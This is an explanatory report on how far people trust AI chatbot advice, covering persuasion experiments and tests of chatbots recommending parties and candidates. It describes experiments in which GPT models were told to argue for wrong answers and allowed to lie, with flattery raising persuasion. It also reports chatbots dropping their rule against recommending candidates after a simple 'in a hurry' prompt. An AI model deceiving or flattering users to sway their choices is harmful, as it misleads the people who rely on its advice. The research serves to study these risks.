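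People can also give an AI system too little weight. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes a fact-checking experiment in which this happened, mainly because people overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The event planners who were more confident in themselves also asked for less advice. People may have relied so heavily on the chatbot for the film questions partly because few of them had any confidence in their own answers.

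### From film trivia to major decisions

Participants could gain or lose up to 60 cents in an experiment with a base payment of £0.30, so the incentive was substantial for this task, even though ten cents is a trivial sum. People with the chatbot still seldom declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes, or a risk to someone's reputation, might have more effect.

High stakes do not necessarily make people sceptical. *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) describes an experiment in which a robot gave random advice on simulated life-or-death decisions. About two thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, although the researchers had told them its advice could be wrong. However, participants knew that nobody's life was at risk, and no experiment of this kind can ethically reproduce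 the consequences of a bad medical decision.

Even with more money at stake, these tasks would still differ from major decisions. People can take weeks over a major decision and talk to friends or a doctor, which gives them more chances to discover a mistake.

For a major decision, the equivalent of "I don't know" might be leaving a contest on the ballot blank, putting off a resignation or waiting to see a doctor. If chatbots make people less willing to do these things, that could help or harm them. A voter with accurate information about an obscure contest may be glad to have voted in it, while someone who resigns on bad advice may not be able to get the job back. The film experiments covered only a case in which saying "I don't know" was usually better than accepting the advice.

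The results probably apply best to decisions people know little about, such as voting in a school board election when they have never heard of the candidates. Like the participants answering film questions, these voters have few memories or opinions that could conflict with a wrong answer. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner knows much that the chatbot doesn't, and has good reason to hold back under Lange's last condition. The experiments do not show whether such a person would use this knowledge or set it aside, as some participants apparently did with films they remembered.

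## Whether people learn which chatbot to trust

Someone who uses the same chatbot every week has more chance to notice its mistakes, and so come to rely on it less, than someone who gets wrong advice once. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues had people take advice from one adviser five times in a row. People learned to rely less on a chatbot that kept giving wrong answers, but only if they found out the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, the chatbot that kept giving wrong answers had as much influence as one that was always right.

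### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It falls.) Participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

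The researchers then chose five questions for each participant to discuss with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and that its only goal was to make the participant choose that answer, and they allowed it to lie. In Experiment 1, participants knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

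The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In every group it agreed with two of the participant's original answers and disagreed with the other two, so how often it agreed was unrelated to its accuracy. In the fifth conversation, the test, it always disagreed with the participant. In Experiment 1 this made it right for about half of the participants in each group, so differences between the groups should reflect its track record rather than the accuracy of its final advice.

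Some people would change their answer even if the adviser had no influence on them. The researchers estimated how many from each person's initial confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{chance of switching}=\frac{1-c}{2}$$

By this formula, a person who is certain never switches, and a person with no idea switches half the time. For the test, the researchers chose questions that participants were very unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a baseline of (1 − 0.21) / 2, or about 40%.

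### With feedback and without it

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, 95% adopted the answer of the chatbot that had always been right, 80% that of the chatbot that had been right half the time, and 61% that of the chatbot that had always been wrong. Only the difference between the always-right and always-wrong chatbots was statistically significant.

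Even the always-wrong chatbot did much better than the 40% baseline. This is surprising because the questions had two options, so anyone who spotted the pattern should have picked the other answer. Most students followed the chatbot even though they had noticed a problem. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one.

Participants resisted the always-wrong chatbot better on the earlier questions, which they had felt sure about. When it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because they were unsure of the last question.

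Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who received no feedback. They adopted the always-right chatbot's last answer 90% of the time, the half-right chatbot's 88% and the always-wrong chatbot's 89%.

These students could sometimes tell when an answer was wrong. In the first conversation, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they adopted 88% of its right answers but only 54% of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer did not make them warier of the chatbot later, though. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

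The experiment may make learning look harder than it is. Checking the adviser against their own confident opinions did not help the students, because half of the confident answers they discussed were wrong. A user who knows a subject well has a better chance of catching a bad adviser.

The robot experiment on simulated drone strikes, in which the advice was random, also gave people no feedback. According to UC Merced, their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. They felt significantly more confident when the robot's random advice matched their choice.

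### People who were sure of the right answer

Experiment 3 made persuasion harder. For the last conversation, the researchers picked the question that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students saw only a hint, a single message stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. Chance alone would have led about 3% to switch. These are the shares who gave up their right answer:

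| Last answer came from | Chatbot always right before | Chatbot always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the record again made no significant difference. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds that a student would switch by about eight in conversations and about five with hints, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore learn from a chatbot's record much as they would from any signal that has been right or wrong before, without needing to build rapport. The chatbot's arguments persuade some more of them, whatever its record.

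Knowledge offers some protection against a chatbot's wrong answers. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% sure of their answer adopted a chatbot's right answers about 17 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. But participants were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

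The transcripts also suggest that flattery makes a chatbot more persuasive. When the chatbot flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds that the participant would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the link.

### Trust that starts high

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who took advice came from an online recruitment site, and all received feedback. The adviser had been right either every time or half the time. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers told both them and the model to argue for an assigned answer.

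Over all five conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In the last conversation, 90% adopted the chatbot's answer if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. The human adviser's record made little difference (51% and 45%).

This is little evidence of how a chatbot would compare with a doctor or a financial adviser, because the human advisers had no special knowledge and about half the time had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen. Their explanations may have been too weak for a good record to make up for. Their messages were also much shorter, with a median of 56 characters against the chatbot's 237.

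In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4, 83% of people adopted the chatbot's answer when it disagreed with them. After four right answers the figure was 90%, an increase that could be chance. Reliance fell when the chatbot was right only half the time. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and rely on a chatbot more as it gave right answers, but they concluded that trust in chatbots starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

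That conclusion is probably a little too strong. In the always-right group, the chatbot's first answer was always right but its last was right only half the time, which makes the last one harder to accept. The researchers therefore also used the half-right group's first conversation as the baseline, since its answers were also right about half the time. With that baseline, a good record raised reliance from 74% to 90%, although the evidence was weaker in another version of the analysis. In Experiment 3, too, students gave in to the always-right chatbot more often with feedback (67%) than without it (38%). A confirmed record may well add some trust, but people evidently don't need one to start relying heavily on a chatbot.

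The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. They got no reward for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years has had many more chances to notice its mistakes. The questions were puzzles with little emotional weight, and Jones and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to politics, where people hold views that matter to their identity.

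The experiments also differ from ordinary use because the models were told to persuade. An ordinary chatbot isn't told to defend a wrong answer no matter what, so it may win fewer arguments when it is wrong. Even the models in the experiments conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a wrong answer. On the other hand, an ordinary chatbot's errors are scattered among many right answers, which should make them harder to learn from than four errors in a row.

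### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older research seems to point the other way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people abandon a computer's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own next ten forecasts or on the model's.

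Choosing the model paid more on average, $1.78 against $1.38. But people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform their own forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not discourage them from relying on their own judgement in the same way.

Unrealistic expectations may explain part of this. In another of the studies, a model ranked the 50 US states by number of airline passengers. People who had seen none of its forecasts expected it to get 30 states exactly right, but it got six. Those who had seen some still expected 15.

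Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that when people in these studies had not seen any results, they chose the model more often than themselves. Logg and colleagues' own experiments measured how far people move towards advice:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight, all received the same estimate as advice, and then revised their guesses. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. People also relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm when they forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. Researchers who study decision-making expected the opposite when asked to predict the attraction result.

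These older findings fit the newer ones better than their names suggest. People start with high expectations of a machine and lower them when they see it fail, but how much influence the machine keeps varies. The statistical model of Dietvorst and colleagues produced only a number, while a chatbot can argue for its answer. In Experiment 3, after four known errors, only 6% of students followed a wrong hint, but 21% followed a wrong answer that came with a conversation.

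People don't always rely heavily on machines at first, though. Even with the algorithm label, Logg and colleagues' participants moved less than halfway towards advice that was nearly perfect. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Joshua Zonca and others in which 89 people took advice from seven artificial advisers of varying quality. They gave too much weight to their own opinions, even when the researchers told them how good each adviser was, and lost the most by underusing the best ones. People may defer to a chatbot mainly when they have no firm view of their own.

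### What people say about AI advice

In surveys, most people prefer human experts. A Gallup poll of US adults in spring 2026 found that about eight in ten had at least some confidence in financial advisers, while about three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that only 3% trusted AI "a great deal". Yet *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* (Revell, 2026) reports that 18% of those who had sought financial guidance had used AI tools, and only about a third had gone to a professional adviser.

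People also favour experts when they imagine a specific decision. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a 2021 study in which participants imagined deciding whether to have immediate surgery for a tumour or wait a year, and whether to move their savings out of oil and gas companies. A human expert changed their minds more than an AI system did, especially about the tumour. Logg and colleagues had compared algorithms with ordinary people, which helps explain the different result. The 2021 study also predates ChatGPT, and its participants responded to a description of an AI system rather than talking with one.

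Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that whether people prefer advice from AI or from a person depends on the task. MIT Sloan describes one meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task needs no personal touch. If so, people would probably want a person's advice about a marriage or a career. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, over two decades of experiments. They argue that this aversion is changing rapidly and often depends on how researchers study it.

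Many people can use chatbots for advice even when many say they distrust them, partly because the users and the distrusters may be different people. If three in ten adults have some confidence in AI's financial advice and about one in five advice seekers use it, every user could be someone who trusts it. Cost also matters. Only 14% of the Gen Z adults who sought guidance went to a professional adviser, and someone who can't afford one may ask a chatbot while still believing the adviser would be better.

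Survey respondents are also judging AI in general, whereas a chatbot user is judging a particular answer with plausible-sounding reasons. In the clearest example of the same people both distrusting a chatbot and relying on it, students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong chatbot as unreliable shortly after most of them had followed its advice. General scepticism about AI is therefore weak protection against a specific piece of bad advice.

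### Which decisions supply feedback

The feedback in these experiments was immediate, unambiguous and always correct. Few major decisions provide such feedback. Suppose a person thinks an adviser is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing between two options. Four right answers in a row raise the chance that the adviser is always right from 50% to 94%, because a guesser would get all four right only once in 16 attempts.

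Suppose, with invented figures, that good investment advice beats the investor's own choice in 55% of years and worthless advice does so in 50%. If the advice beats the investor's choice four years in a row, the chance that it is good rises only from 50% to 59%, because the two rates are so close. An investor can therefore get plenty of numbers and still learn very little about the adviser.

People get the best feedback on facts that someone else soon checks, such as a registration deadline or the notice period in a contract. A test or an examination can also settle some medical questions within days. But the chatbot's advice can affect whether a person gets that feedback. Someone it sends to a doctor will hear whether the worry was justified, while someone it tells to wait may recover and never learn whether waiting was a serious risk.

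A job can go badly for reasons no adviser could have foreseen, and few people change jobs often enough to judge a chatbot's career advice by its track record. Advice about a relationship or a vote may never be shown to be right or wrong, a point Jones and colleagues make about interpersonal and political matters generally.

People may carry over trust from questions they can check to questions they can't. A voter who has confirmed that a chatbot was right about several candidates' records might reasonably believe it about another candidate's record, and then less reasonably accept its view of whom to vote for. Experiment 1 shows that a few right answers can lead people to accept a wrong one. After answering four puzzles correctly, the chatbot argued for a wrong answer to a fifth with 24 of the students, and all but one of them adopted it.

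## Chatbots asked which party or candidate to choose

Most Dutch voters say they are unlikely to ask a chatbot for help with their vote, though younger people are more willing. Before the general election of October 2025, de León, Votta and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked 1,220 people how likely they were to seek a chatbot's advice on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten said it was likely, 13% said they might, and 77% said it was unlikely. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17% said it was likely, compared with 6% of those 55 and over. The researchers estimated that about 1.8 million people nationally were likely to ask, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children.

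Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). The US surveys cover broader uses. In a 2026 poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, 9% of voters had used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. Many of these people may only want a summary of the news.

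Anthropic has published a much smaller figure. In about 0.01% of a sample of US conversations with Claude from late September 2026, users asked whom or what to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. This figure is compatible with the surveys because they count people, while Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who asks about their ballot in one of hundreds of conversations a year would count fully in a survey but add very little to Anthropic's percentage.

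### How voting advice applications work

Researchers usually judge chatbots' recommendations against those of voting advice applications. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes, had 38 political statements for the 2025 election. Each party gives its position on every statement and can explain it. Users respond to the same statements and choose which parties to compare, and the program ranks those parties by how closely they agree with the user (*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, 2025). The Dutch tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas work similarly, with about 30 questions.

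Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a simple version of this calculation that also allows for how much the voter cares about each issue:

$$\text{congruence}_j=-\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\lvert x_i-z_{ij}\rvert$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the position of party *j*, *w*ᵢ is the importance the voter gives the issue, and *K* is the number of issues. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and disagreement makes the score more negative. Here is an invented voter with two parties to choose from, with positions on a scale from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5:

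| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Climate | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Taxes and spending | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Party A scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 5) = −15 and Party B scores −(5 × 4) = −20, so the tool would recommend Party A. If it ignored importance, Party A would be six points away from the voter and Party B four, so it would recommend Party B. The designers of these tools therefore influence the result through their choice of formula and questions. But they publish the method, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A chatbot does not show how it chose a party, and it may not have compared the positions one by one.

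### Tests with invented voters

Before the 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. It gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, asked for voting advice, and compared the answers with those of the voting aids StemWijzer and Kieskompas (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, Euronews, 2025). *AP warns* (2025), the authority's announcement, reports that two parties came first in more than 56% of cases. These were the far-right PVV, with about 30%, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with about 25% (Dutch News, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). One chatbot put one of these two parties first more than 80% of the time.

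Every party had the same number of profiles, and Erikson counts 15 parties. If the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, those two parties would have come first in about 13% of cases (2 out of 15). Some profiles may have been a closer match for a neighbouring party, but that could hardly explain a figure four times as high. The chatbots almost never suggested several other parties, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, even to voters who agreed with those parties on everything.

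Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a chatbot places a voter on the left or right and then picks a party that seems a safe choice for that side. He also thought that chatbots may fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. Both explanations fit the results, and the two favoured parties were also the ones forecasters expected to win the most seats. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often, so prominence cannot be the whole explanation. According to The Jakarta Post (2025), the authority attributed the failings to the way chatbots work. It did not accuse the companies of deliberate bias.

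Chatbots may do worse in local elections, because less has been written about the parties. In a follow-up before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, according to Erikson. Written questions in the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cite a news report that a voting aid recommended parties that were not standing.

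In February and March 2026, Danish researchers created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper questionnaire and asked several models to recommend a party for them. The models suggested the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often, and some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

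The Danish team also had the models answer a candidate questionnaire themselves, and all of them scored in the centre or to the left of it. However, the three parties they favoured when advising voters come from the left, the centre and the right. The Dutch result doesn't fit a simple left-wing bias either. A chatbot's own political leaning, as these questionnaires measure it, is evidently a poor predictor of which parties it will recommend.

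In March 2026, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, created profiles of five imaginary Hungarian voters, one for each party with a national list. Each profile contained that party's exact positions, obtained from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. Each voter therefore agreed completely with one party, which should have made the profiles as easy as possible to match. Researchers gave each profile to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ten times and asked whom to vote for. They then did the same again, asking what percentage of the voter's views matched each party, which brought the total to 200 answers.

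The preliminary report, Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), covers the profiles of the two main rivals, the governing party Fidesz and the opposition party Tisza. When asked whom to vote for, the chatbots did much better with Fidesz voters:

| Chatbot and voter's party | Identified the voter's party as the best match | Mentioned Tisza at all |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz | 50% | 10% |
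| ChatGPT, Tisza | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini, Fidesz | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini, Tisza | 10% | 70% |

Each row covers only ten answers, so 10% is a single answer. But the difference between Gemini's ten out of ten for Fidesz and one out of ten for Tisza is too large to be due to chance. In half of its answers to the Tisza voter, ChatGPT said the closest match was the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of winning the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament. All ten of ChatGPT's answers to this voter also discussed parties that were not running.

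The chatbots may have been using outdated information about Hungarian politics. Atkinson and Saproza write that a model's knowledge stops at a certain date, so it can miss campaign events unless it searches online. Liberties did not test this explanation. Simon notes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, so the chatbots had largely overlooked the winning party. Liberties doesn't claim that this affected the result.

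ChatGPT's match percentages were also incomplete and inconsistent. It scored Fidesz and the Democratic Coalition in 90% of its answers but never gave Tisza a score. Given the same Fidesz profile twice, it put the voter's match with the Socialist party at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. A 70% match is supposed to mean that the party shares 70% of the voter's views, but a voter could easily misread it as a 70% chance that the chatbot is right.

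Liberties, which wants the EU to regulate these chatbots more strictly, tested them on only two days, with one wording for each question. It has since published a full report that also describes the guidance as unreliable and inconsistent, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026).

### A test with real voters' opinions

Chatbots did better in a newer, larger German test. Atkinson and Saproza used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's position on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and how important each issue was to that person. They left out age, class and party loyalty, and told the model to recommend one party.

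The researchers then scored how well each of seven parties matched each voter's views, using political scientists' ratings of the parties' positions. Gemini recommended the party with the highest score to just under 70% of voters. For a slim majority, it chose a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for. In just over 10% of cases, following its advice would have risked a worse match. People with little interest in politics or little formal education stood to gain the most.

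Part of that gain follows from the design, because Gemini considered only the three issues that determined the score, while the voters may also have cared about a party's leader, its chances of governing or other policies. The agreement with the formula is better evidence than the gain that the model could do the matching, and it suggests that chatbots can handle the task when they have a few clear positions. The test can't show whether they would do as well in an ordinary conversation, where a voter might describe their views vaguely or mention a single grievance.

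The remaining 30% or so did not cancel out. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and almost never recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties. Random mistakes would give some voters a worse match without helping any party much overall, but mistakes that mostly favour one party could give it a real advantage if enough people followed the advice.

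### Error rates before the US midterms

Tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 mainly covered facts, such as registration deadlines and the names of candidates. The tests' published error rates range from 0% to 90%.

The lowest error rates come from *AI and Elections* (2026), for which States United, a US organisation, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries common questions about voting. States United counted an answer as inaccurate if any claim in it contradicted an official state website. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's were inaccurate. In January and February 2026, none of the 402 answers were inaccurate.

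The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger study of seven AI products and, with Gardner (2026), described it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers asked the products about 63 closely contested races, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and had collected more than 150,000 answers by late October. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

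The highest figures come from Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
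|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Basic questions about voting, in three states | Any factual error | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | How to vote | A fact that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | How to vote | Any wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Election news | Any factual error | Nearly 36% |
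| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Election news | Error, bias or poor sources | 90% |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. An answer can fail Forum AI's broader test for relying on a poor source, even if all its facts are right. States United recorded omissions separately and didn't count them as errors. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, so at least that share would have contained an error if omissions had counted.

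Accuracy also depends on the question. A state publishes the date of its primary, and the answer is the same for everyone who lives there. Political news changes faster and is more open to dispute. The BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* found similar errors in candidate lists before the 2026 Welsh election. Gemini's list of likely candidates for one constituency included a member of the Welsh parliament who had died the year before.

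Results also vary between chatbots. In the October sample, Claude's answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. States United tested neither Claude nor Copilot, but that could explain only part of the difference between the two sets of results, because ChatGPT made no errors in States United's second round. The October questions covered many more places and were asked closer to the election, and either could have made them harder.

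States United's fall to zero is also limited evidence of improvement. The first round used three questions in six states, while the second used more kinds of question in only three states. During the second round, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claims that could be false. All 79 answers collected through one Google account took this form. ChatGPT's improvement isn't affected by the format change, but it could still reflect the change in questions.

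Refusals can lower an error rate in the same way if they aren't counted as errors. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of Spanish-language questions about voting produced a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A chatbot that answers fewer questions in Spanish can therefore look more accurate even though it gives Spanish speakers less help.

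Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used its API, a connection for software developers, so some of Claude's usual safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot answers election questions.

### Rules against recommending candidates

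AI companies have tried to prevent their chatbots from telling people how to vote. Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Atkinson and Saproza, who quote this instruction, found that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published election policies for the 2026 midterms, but Microsoft and SpaceX, the company behind Grok, did not.

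NPR tested five chatbots shortly before the midterms for a story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Its reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulation, and an independent worried about the cost of living. At first, all five declined to recommend anyone. The reporters then told them the voter was in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI had given both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, while Gemini continued to decline.

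None of the chatbots gave the independent a list. Views on abortion or guns point clearly to one of the two main US parties, but politicians of every party promise to lower the cost of living. The chatbots therefore helped the two voters whose choice was already fairly obvious and refused the one who probably needed advice most. This was one test with three imaginary voters in one state, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

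OpenAI said that NPR had tried to provoke a particular response and that most people don't use ChatGPT this way. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of how often chatbots recommend candidates, but getting around the rule took no technical skill, and plenty of real voters are in a hurry. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic trains Claude to avoid political questions that could expose biases. Claude still recommended Karen Bass to Mia Taylor in Los Angeles after she asked for links to progressive groups and help with strategic voting.

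Anthropic said in its defence that Claude had presented its two lists as answers to the criteria in the prompt. This has some merit, since a voting advice application also tells people which parties fit the views they have entered, and few would call that an endorsement. But the application uses one published method for everybody, whereas a chatbot can favour a party by following a rule for some voters and breaking it for others. In Hungary, Gemini openly advised the Fidesz voter to choose Fidesz but gave the Tisza voter only an analysis of the options.

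ChatGPT and Gemini often told the Hungarian voters that they couldn't say whom to choose, but then described in detail which parties suited them best. Liberties suspects that the opening caveat made the advice that followed seem more trustworthy, though it didn't test this on any users. The caveat couldn't help a voter spot a bad match, because it was about voting advice in general and didn't identify which answers were likely to be wrong.

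Some authorities want chatbots to refuse to give voting advice. The Dutch data protection authority called on companies to stop their systems acting as voting guides, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), and Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far and would prefer independent audits of the advice. Companies can also direct people to better sources. Claude shows a banner for TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service, outside the generated answer, so the banner doesn't depend on the answer being right. Google's cautious approach of showing only lists of links was less successful. The lists never recommended the state's official election website, which Google's written summaries had mentioned in 55.6% of cases.

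### The case for asking a chatbot

One argument for letting chatbots give voting advice is that they could reach voters whom other tools miss. Atkinson and Saproza note that people who use voting advice applications tend to be young, highly educated and very interested in politics, so the help goes mostly to those who need it least. Stanford Impact Labs makes the same point about American voter guides. Many people already have a chatbot on their phones and can ask it questions in their own words.

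A chatbot can also explain things. Someone who doesn't understand a statement in the Wahl-O-Mat may click an answer at random, according to Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University, who has studied chatbots for voters. In his research, people without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards, though feeling informed is weak evidence of learning. Zhu would use AI to find out about parties, but he says nobody should ask ChatGPT which party is best just before voting.

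A questionnaire also limits voters to the issues its designers chose. A chatbot lets them begin with whatever matters to them, such as a hospital closure or a bus route. But a voter who mentions only one issue may get a recommendation that goes against their views on everything else.

Some developers have tried to combine the two approaches. Wahl.Chat, which launched before the 2025 German election, answers questions from the parties' manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed the point. At Tilburg University, Naomi Kamoen has helped develop a chatbot that explains difficult terms in Dutch voting tools using answers written by researchers. Both projects base their answers on supplied texts rather than on whatever the model learned in training. But voters have to know that these tools exist, so the tools may reach much the same educated audience as the questionnaires.

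Accuracy seems to be improving, though no one has repeated a test over several years. Fortune (2024) reported that workshop participants in early 2024 judged more than half of the election answers from five models to be inaccurate and 40% to be harmful. The later US tests of voting information found far fewer errors. For party recommendations, the only hint of progress is that Gemini 3 Flash did fairly well in Germany in 2026 after other chatbots had done badly in the Netherlands in 2025. The countries, parties and questions were all different, so the better result may not be due to newer models.

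How good a chatbot has to be depends on what the voter would do without it. The Dutch chatbots would have been a poor substitute for an hour with StemWijzer, but a voter who would otherwise have guessed from the names on the ballot might still have gained from an imperfect match. Atkinson and Saproza come closest to testing this, because they compared the chatbot's choice with people's actual votes, but those people had all chosen a party without the chatbot.

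### How sure the recommendations sounded

None of these tests measured how sure the chatbots sounded when they recommended a party or candidate, but several of the researchers describe the tone as a danger. Liberties calls it confident and authoritative even when the answer was plainly wrong, and the headline of its article about the findings, *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* (Arning, 2026), includes the phrase "very confident advice". But the Liberties report doesn't count hedges or expressions of certainty. It states that the chatbots rarely conveyed uncertainty, but also that they often began by warning that no exact match was possible. These statements could both be true if the warnings were general and the analysis after them was not hedged.

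*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports Forum AI's finding that many of the wrong or biased answers were given with misleading confidence, but doesn't explain how this confidence was judged. States United advises voters not to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, but its researchers recorded only the answers' accuracy, completeness, content and sources, not their tone.

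Liberties could have used the answers it already had to measure whether chatbots sounded less sure when they were wrong. Gemini received the same Tisza profile ten times and identified the right party once. If it sounded less sure in the other nine answers, an attentive voter would have had some warning. If all ten sounded equally sure, the voter could have found the problem only by asking again, and even then might have got the same wrong answer.

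## What chatbots do to voters' knowledge and choices

Even without recommending a party, a chatbot can affect a vote by arguing for one side or by explaining the issues to an undecided voter. Researchers have tested both in randomised experiments. Chatbots told to argue for a candidate changed some people's stated choice after a single conversation. Most chatbots built to inform voters taught them something but barely changed which side they preferred.

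### Chatbots told to argue for a candidate

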